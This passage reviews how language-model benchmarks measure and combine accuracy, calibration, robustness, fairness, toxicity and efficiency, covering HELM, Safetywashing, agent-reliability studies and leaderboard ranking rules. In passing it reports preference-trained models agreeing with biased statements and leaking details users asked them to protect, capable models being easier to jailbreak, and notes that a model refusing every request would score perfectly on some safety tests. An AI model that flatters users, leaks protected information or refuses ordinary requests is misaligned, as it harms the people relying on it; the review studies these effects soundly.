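For each scenario, Liang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of measures across the models. A correlation of 1 means the models' scores lie on a rising line, −1 means they lie on a falling line, and 0 means the two measures have no linear relation.

| Measures | Relation across models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness and fairness | Very strong and positive in every scenario |
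| Accuracy and calibration on OpenBookQA | Above 0.8 |
| Accuracy and calibration error on HellaSwag | Above 0.85 |
| Fairness and gender bias in generated text | Above 0.5 on average |
| Toxicity and the other measures | Near zero on average |
| Efficiency and the other measures | Weak |

In HELM, more accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, although both scenarios test common sense. This reversal can occur without any difference in how well the models judge their answers. If confidence stays the same, higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for overconfident models and widens it for underconfident ones. For example, two models that always report 0.5 confidence and are right 60% and 80% of the time have expected calibration errors of 0.1 and 0.3. HELM's correlations don't show whether this happened, but they do show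 that more accurate models aren't always better calibrated.

In HELM, models that stayed accurate when names or dialect changed tended to write text in which one gender appeared more often. This link between fairness and gender bias surprised Liang and colleagues. A correlation across different models can't establish a trade-off, though they call this a clear one. The correlation may partly reflect accuracy, because HELM's fairness score measures accuracy on altered questions. If the correct answers mention more men than women, a model that gets more of them right will also use more male words.

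Toxicity was close to zero for nearly every model, so it varied little with the other measures. In some scenarios, the less gender-biased models were more toxic. T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but among the three least gender-biased, while OpenAI's davinci was among the four most gender-biased and one of the less toxic. A developer who checked only one of these harms could easily pick a model that does badly on the other.

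### Why robustness and fairness follow accuracy

Part of HELM's strongest correlation comes from the way it defines the measures. If the original question counts as one of the variants, then:

worst-case accuracy = accuracy × share of right answers that survive the perturbations

Suppose models' accuracies are spread evenly between 20% and 90%, and the share of right answers that survive typos is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, independently of accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and worst-case accuracy is about 0.87, even though some models lose half their right answers to typos and others lose none. If the surviving share varies only between 70% and 90%, the correlation is 0.98.

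Dividing worst-case accuracy by accuracy gives the share of accuracy that remains under perturbation, which is a better measure of what the perturbations do. For TNLG v2 on NarrativeQA, accuracy drops from 72.6% to 38.9%, so the share is 0.54.

Liang and colleagues were surprised that fairness rose with accuracy, because several earlier studies had reported trade-offs between the two. They don't think their result contradicts those studies, which measured fairness differently and mostly trained models for a particular task, whereas HELM only prompted existing models.

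### A trade-off inside every model

Two measures can trade off even when they are correlated for reasons other than how they are defined. Suppose a developer tunes three models of different sizes to withstand typos, and the tuning lowers each model's accuracy by three points but raises its worst-case accuracy by five.

| Model | Accuracy / robustness before | Accuracy / robustness after |
|---|---|---|
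| Small | 50 / 40 | 47 / 45 |
| Medium | 70 / 60 | 67 / 65 |
| Large | 90 / 80 | 87 / 85 |

The tuning lowered the accuracy of all three models, but a researcher who saw only the correlations between accuracy and robustness could miss this trade-off. The correlation across the three models is 1 both before and after the tuning, and 0.97 when all six versions are pooled.

The correlation arises because the larger models are better at both tasks, and these 20-point differences are much larger than the effect of the tuning. A customer with the small model can gain on both measures by switching to the large one. The developer of the large model has no better model to switch to and has to choose between the 90/80 and 87/85 versions, which form the Pareto frontier.

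It would also be a mistake to infer from a negative correlation across models that two measures must trade off. If the companies with the most accurate models happened to neglect robustness, accuracy and robustness would be negatively correlated, even if a better training method could improve both.

### Which safety benchmarks track capability

Greater general ability can raise many of a model's scores at once, including scores that developers present as evidence of safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Safetywashing*, whose title means presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

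They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and school mathematics problems. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination captured 71% of the variation in the scores and served as each model's capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, reversing some safety scores so that higher always means safer.

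| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | It finds an answer that the text supplies | 0.77 |
| AdvGLUE | It handles typos, new wording and other perturbations | 0.66 |
| Discrim-Eval | Its decisions don't depend on age, gender or race | 0.33 |
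| CrowS-Pairs | It doesn't favour stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to get round its safety training | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | It doesn't fill gaps in the text with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 0.4 as low. By that standard, TruthfulQA is hard to distinguish from another capability test. The two halves of BBQ give very different results, and Ren and colleagues criticise developers, including Google DeepMind, for reporting the disambiguated half as a safety result.

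The AdvGLUE result is directly relevant to HELM's robustness scores. Scores on the ordinary questions that AdvGLUE perturbs had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, so adding perturbations did nothing to separate robustness from general ability. Jailbreaks did separate the two, since more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

Whether calibration rose with accuracy depended on how calibration was measured. On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found a correlation between calibration and accuracy of 0.955 using the Brier score, but only 0.20 using root-mean-square calibration error. They attribute the difference to the part of the Brier score that shrinks as accuracy rises. They therefore accept the Brier score for comparing methods on one model, but call it highly misleading for comparing models.

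Their recommended replacement also correlates with accuracy. Yang and colleagues later found that higher accuracy tended to come with lower ECE, and HELM's results for HellaSwag and OpenBookQA show that the relation can be strong in either direction. A correlation of 0.20 on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that calibration error measures something separate from accuracy.

The sample is also small. With only 26 models, a correlation of −0.37 has a 95% interval from about −0.7 to just above zero, and models from the same family aren't really independent. The strong results, such as those for ETHICS and sycophancy, are much better supported than the claim that capable models do worse on ambiguous BBQ questions, although HELM reported a similar pattern.

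A benchmark with a strong correlation can still be useful. Someone who asks a medical question benefits from a truthful answer whether it came from safety research or a larger model. The objection in *Safetywashing* is about credit and effort. If a quality improves anyway as models grow, researchers may do more good by working on something else. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a weak correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test full of random errors would correlate with nothing.

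### What preference training does to one model

To find out whether a change improves one quality at the expense of another, researchers have to make the change and measure both qualities. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) did this in *More RLHF, More Trust?* for four open models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, three from the Pythia family and one from Llama.

They trained each model on about 100,000 examples from an Anthropic dataset of conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless of two replies. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred replies. They then trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a separate model that predicts people's preferences, and another with DPO. They tested the models before this training, after imitation and at the end.

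| Quality | Test | Change by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising 983 morally wrong actions | Errors fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with reinforcement learning and 40.3% with DPO |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing or disagreeing with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% |
| Truthfulness | 817 questions from TruthfulQA | Accuracy fell by 25% on average |
| Privacy | 1,800 attempts to extract details the user had asked the model to protect | Leaks rose by 12% on average |
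| Toxicity | Continuations of toxic prompts, scored by Perspective | No clear change |

So the same training improved one measure and worsened three. The effect of training a single model can also differ widely from the pattern across models, as it does on TruthfulQA. Among the chat models in *Safetywashing*, more capable models tended to score as more truthful on this benchmark, with a correlation of 0.81. But when Li and colleagues trained a given model on people's preferences, its score fell.

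The ethics and stereotype results may both reflect a greater tendency to answer "yes". Li and colleagues suggest that preference training made the models more inclined to agree with users, so they said "yes" to biased statements more often. The ethics test asked whether an action was against human morality, and the correct answer to all 983 questions was "yes". A model that answered "yes" to everything would have a perfect ethics score and the worst possible stereotype score. To show that the models had become better at moral judgement, the test would also need harmless actions, for which the right answer is "no".

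Imitating the preferred replies, the stage before reinforcement learning, also caused most of the rise in stereotyped answers and most of the fall in truthfulness, while reinforcement learning caused most of the extra privacy leaks. The toxicity results fit the dataset. Perspective classed 5.7% of the preferred replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones as toxic, so imitation taught the models to produce some toxic text, and the comparison with rejected replies then taught them to avoid it.

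Li and colleagues expect larger models to show similar trends, but they didn't test this. They also used one general dataset, whereas a developer can add examples aimed at privacy or stereotypes. The study is good evidence that preference training can harm qualities it doesn't target, but it doesn't show that this harm is unavoidable.

More recent work shows that a targeted change can improve calibration with little loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the reward, which removed most of their model's calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point, a trade-off few users would object to.

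### Accuracy and reliability in agents

Language models now often work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser. An agent's mistakes can have immediate effects, such as a wrong refund. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to test whether agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate.

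The researchers tested each agent on the 165 validation questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test, after dropping 24 that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

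| Group | The twelve metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change and when instructions change wording |
| Predictability | Calibration (1 − ECE); confidence ranking (AUROC); 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; mildness of the violations |

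Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They keep safety separate because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

Their online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages results over both benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent scores 0.16 higher on reliability than the least accurate, mostly because its predictability is 0.81 rather than 0.43. Its consistency is 0.77 compared with 0.72, and its robustness is 0.97 compared with 0.92.

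Progress was uneven across the benchmarks. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a reliability of 0.81, and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 0.89. Accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5% between the two models. On GAIA, the tracker showed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to be no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of possible actions makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent searching the open web can go wrong in more ways.

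Safety improved along with capability. *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that an old, small model completed only 36% of tasks without a violation, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. GPT-4o judged these cases, so the figures also depend on its accuracy.

### Calibration without better ranking

The tracker's pages on GAIA and on Google's models, *Benchmark* and *Provider*, show how calibration and confidence ranking can part ways:

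| Model on GAIA | Accuracy | Same outcome | Calibration | Confidence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but confidence ranking fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above chance. The newer agent made far fewer mistakes, but its confidence would give a company little help in deciding which answers to send to a person.

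The better calibration score may only reflect higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy on this scale, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's calibration score and accuracy are both 0.79. GPT-5.5's calibration score of 0.88 is well above its accuracy of 0.63, so its confidence did contain information about how often it was right. Rabanser and colleagues' finding that calibration has improved therefore holds for some models, but the size of the improvement is hard to judge without correcting for accuracy.

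Although confidence ranking stagnated on some tasks, it rose on τ-bench from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. The simulated customer's replies during the task may help the agent judge whether it is succeeding, while a web search gives no such feedback.

### Are smaller models more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. The metric for consistent outcomes offers another explanation. For each task, with p̂ as the share of successful runs, it is:

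outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

An agent gets a consistency score of 1 if it succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. It also scores 1 if it fails all five.

Low accuracy raises the score even when success is pure luck. If every run has the same chance p of success, the expected score over five runs is:

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5

This baseline is 0.64 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GAIA and 0.47 at Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Both models actually scored 0.84, so Haiku exceeded its baseline by less. Haiku also scored lower than Gemini on the other three consistency metrics, which compare the agents' actions and use of resources. Low accuracy doesn't fully explain those lower scores, because another model with an accuracy of only 25.7% scored higher than Gemini on all three.

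Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but this formula shows that the claim is too strong. The predictability score has the same problem because it is based on the Brier score, which *Safetywashing* found to follow accuracy almost perfectly. Since predictability accounts for most of the difference in reliability between the least and most accurate agents, even the modest gains in reliability may largely be gains in accuracy. This makes the gap between reliability and accuracy look wider. However, most robustness scores were already near their maximum, which limited how much the average could rise.

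The robustness metrics avoid HELM's built-in correlation with accuracy. They divide accuracy under perturbation by ordinary accuracy, so a weak agent that keeps all its right answers scores 1. But they compare averages, so an agent also scores 1 if a new wording makes it pass five tasks it had failed and fail five it had passed. The researchers cap the ratio at 1, so chance can lower a score but never raise it above 1, and chance has a noticeable effect with only 26 tasks in τ-bench.

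Errors in the answer key can also make measures move together, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer scores lower on both accuracy and predictability when the key is wrong. On the original τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability of 0.56. On the tasks without errors, its accuracy was 71.8% and its predictability was 0.78.

### Is reliability a separate goal?

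Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. An agent that was right every time would also be perfectly consistent, and it could be perfectly calibrated by always reporting 100% confidence, but they say agents are far from this point. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering.

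They also concede that progress on reliability can be slower than progress on accuracy without being slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. They doubt this forecast because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

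More consistency isn't always better. A company wants the same refund decision every time, but a writer asking for story ideas wants variety. Rabanser and colleagues let users drop or reweight metrics for this reason. They ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software and, where they could, at temperature zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

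The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* hardly varied between runs of the same question. But those questions are short, and an agent that takes dozens of steps has many more chances to make a mistake.

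## How many scores become one ranking, and what that hides

Someone choosing a model may have dozens of scores but can usually pick only one model. Leaderboards make the choice easier by combining the scores into one ranking, which depends on the rule used to combine them as well as on the models.

### The same scores under different rules

Suppose four models take three tests, each scored from 0 to 100:

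| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Plain average | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 76 | 40 | 65.7 | 0.67 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 70 | 75.0 | 0.78 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65.0 | 0.44 |
| D | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55.0 | 0.11 |

B's plain average is more than nine points higher than A's, although A did better on two of the three tests. A led those two by one point each, and B led test 3 by 30 points. If all three tests count correct answers to questions of similar importance, B should rank higher. If test 3 uses a different kind of score, its 30 points may not be comparable with the others. HELM has this problem even among its accuracy scores, because some of its scenarios count exact matches and others measure how many words an answer shares with a reference.

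A weighted average lets the tester give important tests more influence. But the stated weights can be misleading, because a test affects the order more when models' scores on it differ widely. Each test in the table counts for a third, yet B ranks ahead of A only because of test 3. If the other two tests share the remaining weight, A overtakes B only when test 3 counts for less than about 3%.

Averages have a statistical advantage because chance errors partly cancel. If four tests each have a standard error of two points and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of one point.

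In any average, a strong result can make up for a weak one. A minimum threshold prevents this. If a user requires at least 60 on every test, only B and C qualify, and A's 81 on test 1 doesn't help. Thresholds suit requirements that strong results elsewhere can't offset, such as a memory limit. They work less well for noisy scores, because a tiny difference can decide the result. C passes test 3 with exactly 60. If that test had 200 questions, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, so C's pass could easily be luck.

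A tester can also publish the separate scores without a total, and readers can still draw some conclusions from them. B beats C and D on every test, so no choice of weights would put either ahead of B. That leaves A and B, and the choice between them depends on which tests matter more. With dozens of models and measures, though, fewer models lose to another model on every measure, so readers have to do more of the weighing themselves.

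### How mean win rate depends on the other models

Mean win rate avoids the problem of different scales by ignoring the size of each lead. It is the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over all the tests:

mean win rate = total wins / (number of tests × number of other models)

*HELM Lite*, a smaller 2023 successor to HELM, ranks models by mean win rate because Liang, Mai and colleagues found it dubious to average different kinds of metrics. They acknowledge that a model's mean win rate means little unless you know which other models it was compared with.

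This dependence can reverse a ranking. If only A and B take the three tests, A wins two and leads by 0.67 to 0.33. When C and D join, the order is A, B, C, D on tests 1 and 2, and B, C, D, A on test 3. A now has 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 wins out of a possible 9, still 0.67. B has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, or 0.78, and takes first place although neither model has changed. B overtakes A because it beats C and D on all three tests, while A loses to both on test 3.

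In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in HELM's results for MMLU. They ranked models by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length, which gives the same order as mean win rate. On world history questions, Claude 3 Opus came third of 15 models. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

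Mean win rate is harder than a plain average to rig by training a model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming that training on a test makes the model the best on it. For a suite of 24 tests and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tests under mean win rate and 13 under a plain average. For the 57 subjects of MMLU, the medians were 44.5 and 16. A likely reason is that a very large gain on one test can offset small deficits on many others in an average, whereas a win counts the same however large the lead. The calculation covers only this form of cheating, and a developer might also change a win-rate ranking by entering additional models, as C and D show.

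### Arrow's theorem

Other ranking rules have related problems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also applies to benchmarks, with tests as the voters and models as the candidates. It concerns rules that build an overall ranking from each test's ranking of three or more models. Four conditions seem reasonable:

- The rule produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of test rankings.
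- If every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank A against B.
- No single test always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four. Mean win rate breaks the third, because the results of C and D changed the order of A and B.

Comparing models two at a time and counting which wins more tests satisfies the third condition, but it may not produce a ranking at all. *Beyond Arrow* gives an example from MMLU's formal logic questions, with three measures in the role of voters:

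| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Length of answer in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Any ranking of the three must therefore place some model above one that beats it on two of the three measures. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

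The theorem still allows rules that work on the results a benchmark actually produces. Comparing models in pairs gives a consistent ranking if the models can be lined up, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. *Beyond Arrow* tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures and found that this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them (41%).

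The theorem doesn't apply to plain averages because they use the size of each lead, not just the order. Adding C and D doesn't change the averages of A and B. However, averaging requires scores on a common scale. Testers often rescale each test by how widely the models' scores vary, but that makes the result depend on the other models again.

### Why varied tests give unstable rankings

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) measured how much rankings can shift in seven benchmarks that average scores and 11 that use win rates, including three parts of HELM. It defined diversity as the degree to which a benchmark's tests rank models differently, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings that look random.

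To measure stability in the first group, they simulated replacing some of each test's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the expected order of the models on that test but shrinks the gaps between them, much like giving the test less weight. They used an algorithm to search for the combination of changes that most altered the overall ranking. For the win-rate benchmarks, they ranked the top fifth of models alone, then searched for the weaker models that would most alter that order if added.

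More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that could change order was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tests ranged from common sense to mathematics and which had a diversity of 0.82, 54% of pairs could change order, compared with 12% on SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13. In more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the list.

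These are worst cases, and some of the changes were extreme because the search could replace up to 99% of a test's answers. When it had to keep at least half of them, it could reverse only 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Zhang and Hardt's fitted lines also include artificial benchmarks with no diversity or almost complete randomness, which can make a relation look stronger than it is among real benchmarks.

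Part of the trade-off between varied tests and a stable ranking is unavoidable. The choice of weights can change the average ranking only if the tests put the models in different orders. An unstable ranking may therefore be a sign that the tests measure different qualities, and choosing more similar tests would make it steadier by discarding information. A ranking that combines qualities as different as accuracy, calibration and cost is especially likely to depend on the weights.

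### Rankings for different users

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) describes the problem in terms of utility, the economist's word for the benefit someone gets from a product. A leaderboard orders models as if the only benefit were a higher rank. A user can benefit from a gain in accuracy that doesn't change a model's rank, and may have no use for a top-ranked model that is slow or very large. Users can also benefit from robustness and fairness that the test doesn't measure.

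Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a task where two simple models score 78% and 81% and a large one scores 92%. A lightweight model that scores 85% might suit many people, but a competition for first place gives nobody a reason to build it. They accept that developers build cheaper models anyway because customers want them, but they object that leaderboards add no incentive to do so. They propose that leaderboards publish the resources each model uses and let users choose how much each factor counts or filter out unsuitable models. To design a leaderboard for one type of user, they suggest asking, for example, how much people would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds.

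Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built a leaderboard with adjustable weights. Its total, the Dynascore, first converts every measure into points of performance on the task:

Dynascore = Σ weight × score / exchange rate

The exchange rate for memory, for example, is the number of gigabytes that counts as one point of performance. To estimate it, the program sorts the models by performance. For each pair of neighbours, it divides the difference in memory use by the difference in performance and ignores the sign, then averages the results across pairs. At a rate of two gigabytes per point, saving four gigabytes is worth two points before weighting. By default, performance gets half the weight, and speed, memory, fairness and robustness share the rest equally. Users can change the weights and see the table reorder.

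The exchange rates depend on which models are in the table. In the published results for judging whether a text is positive or negative, RoBERTa and T5 differ by only 0.54 points of performance but by 4.92 gigabytes of memory, or about 9.1 gigabytes per point. The average over all six pairs of neighbours is about 2.4 gigabytes per point. Without that pair's figure, it would be about 1.1, so one near tie more than halves the value of saving memory. Adding a new model can also change the Dynascores. Ma and colleagues stress that the default rates are only a starting point for users to adjust.

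The default weights can also reward a useless model. One entry on the same task was a program that always gave the most common answer. Typos and swapped names never changed its answer, so it scored 100 for both robustness and fairness. It ranked above FastText, a small model, with a Dynascore of 57.94 to FastText's 57.39, although its performance score was only 35.93 to FastText's 53.32. A minimum performance score would have excluded it.

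Two users can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same raw figures. One has a large server and wants the best-performing model, while the other wants the best-performing model that uses less than three gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Performance | Memory | First user's order | Second user's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 4.80 GB | 1 | excluded |
| RoBERTa | 73.74 | 4.14 GB | 2 | excluded |
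| ALBERT | 70.61 | 2.04 GB | 3 | 1 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 1.69 GB | 4 | 2 |

The original HELM study accepts that a single number can simplify decisions. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that choosing to rank models this way always reflects social, ethical and political preferences. A profile reflects such preferences too, since someone has to decide which measures it includes, but it at least lets the second user see that ALBERT needs less than half as much memory as DeBERTa.

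### When people prefer different answers

Users can also disagree about which answers are better. On Arena, formerly LMArena, visitors compare two models' replies and vote for one. Leaderboards of this kind usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength s and estimates:

probability that A's reply wins = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The ranking gives each model a single strength score, so it treats differences in voters' taste as chance. Suppose 60% of voters like short answers and 40% like detailed ones. The top three places may all go to models that write short answers, even if 40% of voters would prefer the fourth model to any of them.

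*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a condition that limits this. No more than roughly 1/*k* of users should prefer any one model outside the top *k* to every model in it. With three places the limit is about 33%, so the list in the example would fail. The paper uses LMArena data to show that the standard method can break this condition and that the proposed alternative gives much stronger guarantees. The alternative protects the preferences of sizeable minorities when choosing the top models, but someone who wants detailed answers still has to find out which of those models writes them.

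Exact ranks can also be misleading when models are nearly tied. Arena's list for business, management and finance ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro 74th, with a score of 1436 ± 5 from 22,455 votes, and an experimental Amazon model 75th, with 1435 ± 23 from 604 votes. The Amazon model's score could plausibly be anywhere from 1412 to 1458, so the order of the two carries almost no information.

### Why HELM became smaller

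HELM's first run processed 12.2 billion tokens in 17.4 million queries, used about 19,500 GPU hours and cost $38,001 in fees. Testing one model on one scenario took about 3,500 queries on average, partly because the team repeated tests with three sets of solved examples and with altered copies of the questions.

HELM Lite used one set of examples and dropped the altered questions, calibration and a costly test of ranking search results. Its team gave a separate reason for each main omission. HELM Lite also added medical, legal and translation tasks.

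The team dropped the altered questions, and with them the robustness and fairness scores, because these scores had closely followed accuracy in HELM. That is a good reason to leave them out of a ranking, since a measure that puts models in almost the same order adds little, but a weaker reason to stop measuring them. The correlation shows that the order is similar, but not how much accuracy a given model loses. TNLG v2, one of HELM's most accurate models, lost almost half its score on NarrativeQA to typos and similar changes. Testing altered versions of 200 questions in each scenario, instead of up to 1,000, would have revealed a drop of that size at a fraction of the cost. The team did limit its claim to the simple versions of these measures that HELM had used.

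HELM dropped calibration because the providers of many newer models no longer gave users token probabilities, which its original method required. Testers can still ask a model to state its confidence, but stated confidence has its own faults, and the results would not have been comparable with HELM's earlier ones. Listing calibration as "not available" for the affected models would have kept the gap visible. With the column removed, a provider that withholds probabilities looks no worse than one that publishes them.

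HELM Lite covered only capabilities and left harms to a separate benchmark, *HELM Safety*, which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues launched in 2024 with five tests and 24 models. The tests were BBQ, XSTest, a set of 100 plainly harmful requests, and two collections of attempts to make models misbehave. Common tests were clearly needed, because in their table of earlier public results, only eight models had a current result on any of the five tests, and none had one on more than three.

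This change has the strongest justification. HELM's toxicity scores had been near zero on ordinary tasks, so tests designed to provoke harmful text are more informative. But separate tests don't show how a quality varies with the task people are using the model for, a drawback HELM's founders had pointed out in 2022. The five tests also need to be combined carefully, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on the three that contain only harmful prompts and lose points only on BBQ and the safe questions in XSTest.

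A smaller benchmark is easier to run on each new model. It is also easier to use, because most readers can't weigh the 98 combinations of scenario and measure that HELM reported. A short, current table is more useful for choosing a model than a full table of models no longer in use. But HELM Lite's overall ranking hid differences that would matter to its users. GPT-4 came first, and GPT-4 Turbo ranked lower because it was worse at following the required answer format, although it did best on medical licensing questions. The much smaller Yi 34B did best on questions about stories.

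According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026. Volunteers still maintain the software, and anyone can use it to run tests. The policy gives no reason, though it mentions the maintainers' limited time, so the closure isn't evidence that measuring many qualities had failed. Releases of the broad version, with all seven measures, had stopped much earlier. systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* dates the last one to November 2023, and the last release of HELM Lite to January 2025.

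Large benchmarks also need continual repair because providers withdraw models and change the software testers use to access them. Two days after maintenance mode began, a correction to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reported that a bug had omitted passages that some questions depended on. Fixing the bug changed some scores slightly. Readers could not have known from the original scores that some of the models had not received these passages.

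### What leaderboards and system cards report in late 2026

No prominent leaderboard has taken over HELM's full set of measures. A reader who wants all seven has to collect them from different places:

| Measure | Examples of where it appears |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Capability leaderboards and developers' system cards |
| Calibration | The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, which ranks by accuracy |
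| Robustness | Special tests such as Humanity's First Exam |
| Fairness | Research studies, such as the one on contact-centre assessments |
| Social bias | BBQ results in some of Anthropic's system cards |
| Toxicity | Research studies that use classifiers such as Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026 |
| Efficiency | Cost, tokens and time per task, beside the Intelligence Index score |

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average that mostly measures how well models complete tasks, and it has no separate component for calibration, fairness or toxicity. Cost and speed are listed beside the score rather than included in it, so users can apply their own limits.

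System cards, which developers publish to describe a model's abilities and risks, cover more kinds of harm. Anthropic's include tests of social bias, political even-handedness and refusals of harmless requests. These concerns overlap with HELM's, but the tests don't use the same measures. A refusal rate, for example, doesn't show how often a model uses abusive language, and a good BBQ score doesn't show whether the model understands a dialect. Calibration is the clearest omission, since neither of the surveys described at the start found calibration results in recent developer reports.

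Averages also leave out how bad the errors are. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) want benchmarks to report rare failures and their severity as well as average results. Suppose two customer-service agents for an airline each make ten mistakes in 1,000 tasks. The first agent's mistakes are all misspelled names, while one of the second's is a wrong refund of $10,000. Both score 99%. A severity scale would separate them, but someone would have to decide how many misspelled names are as bad as one wrong refund, and the airline and its passengers might disagree.
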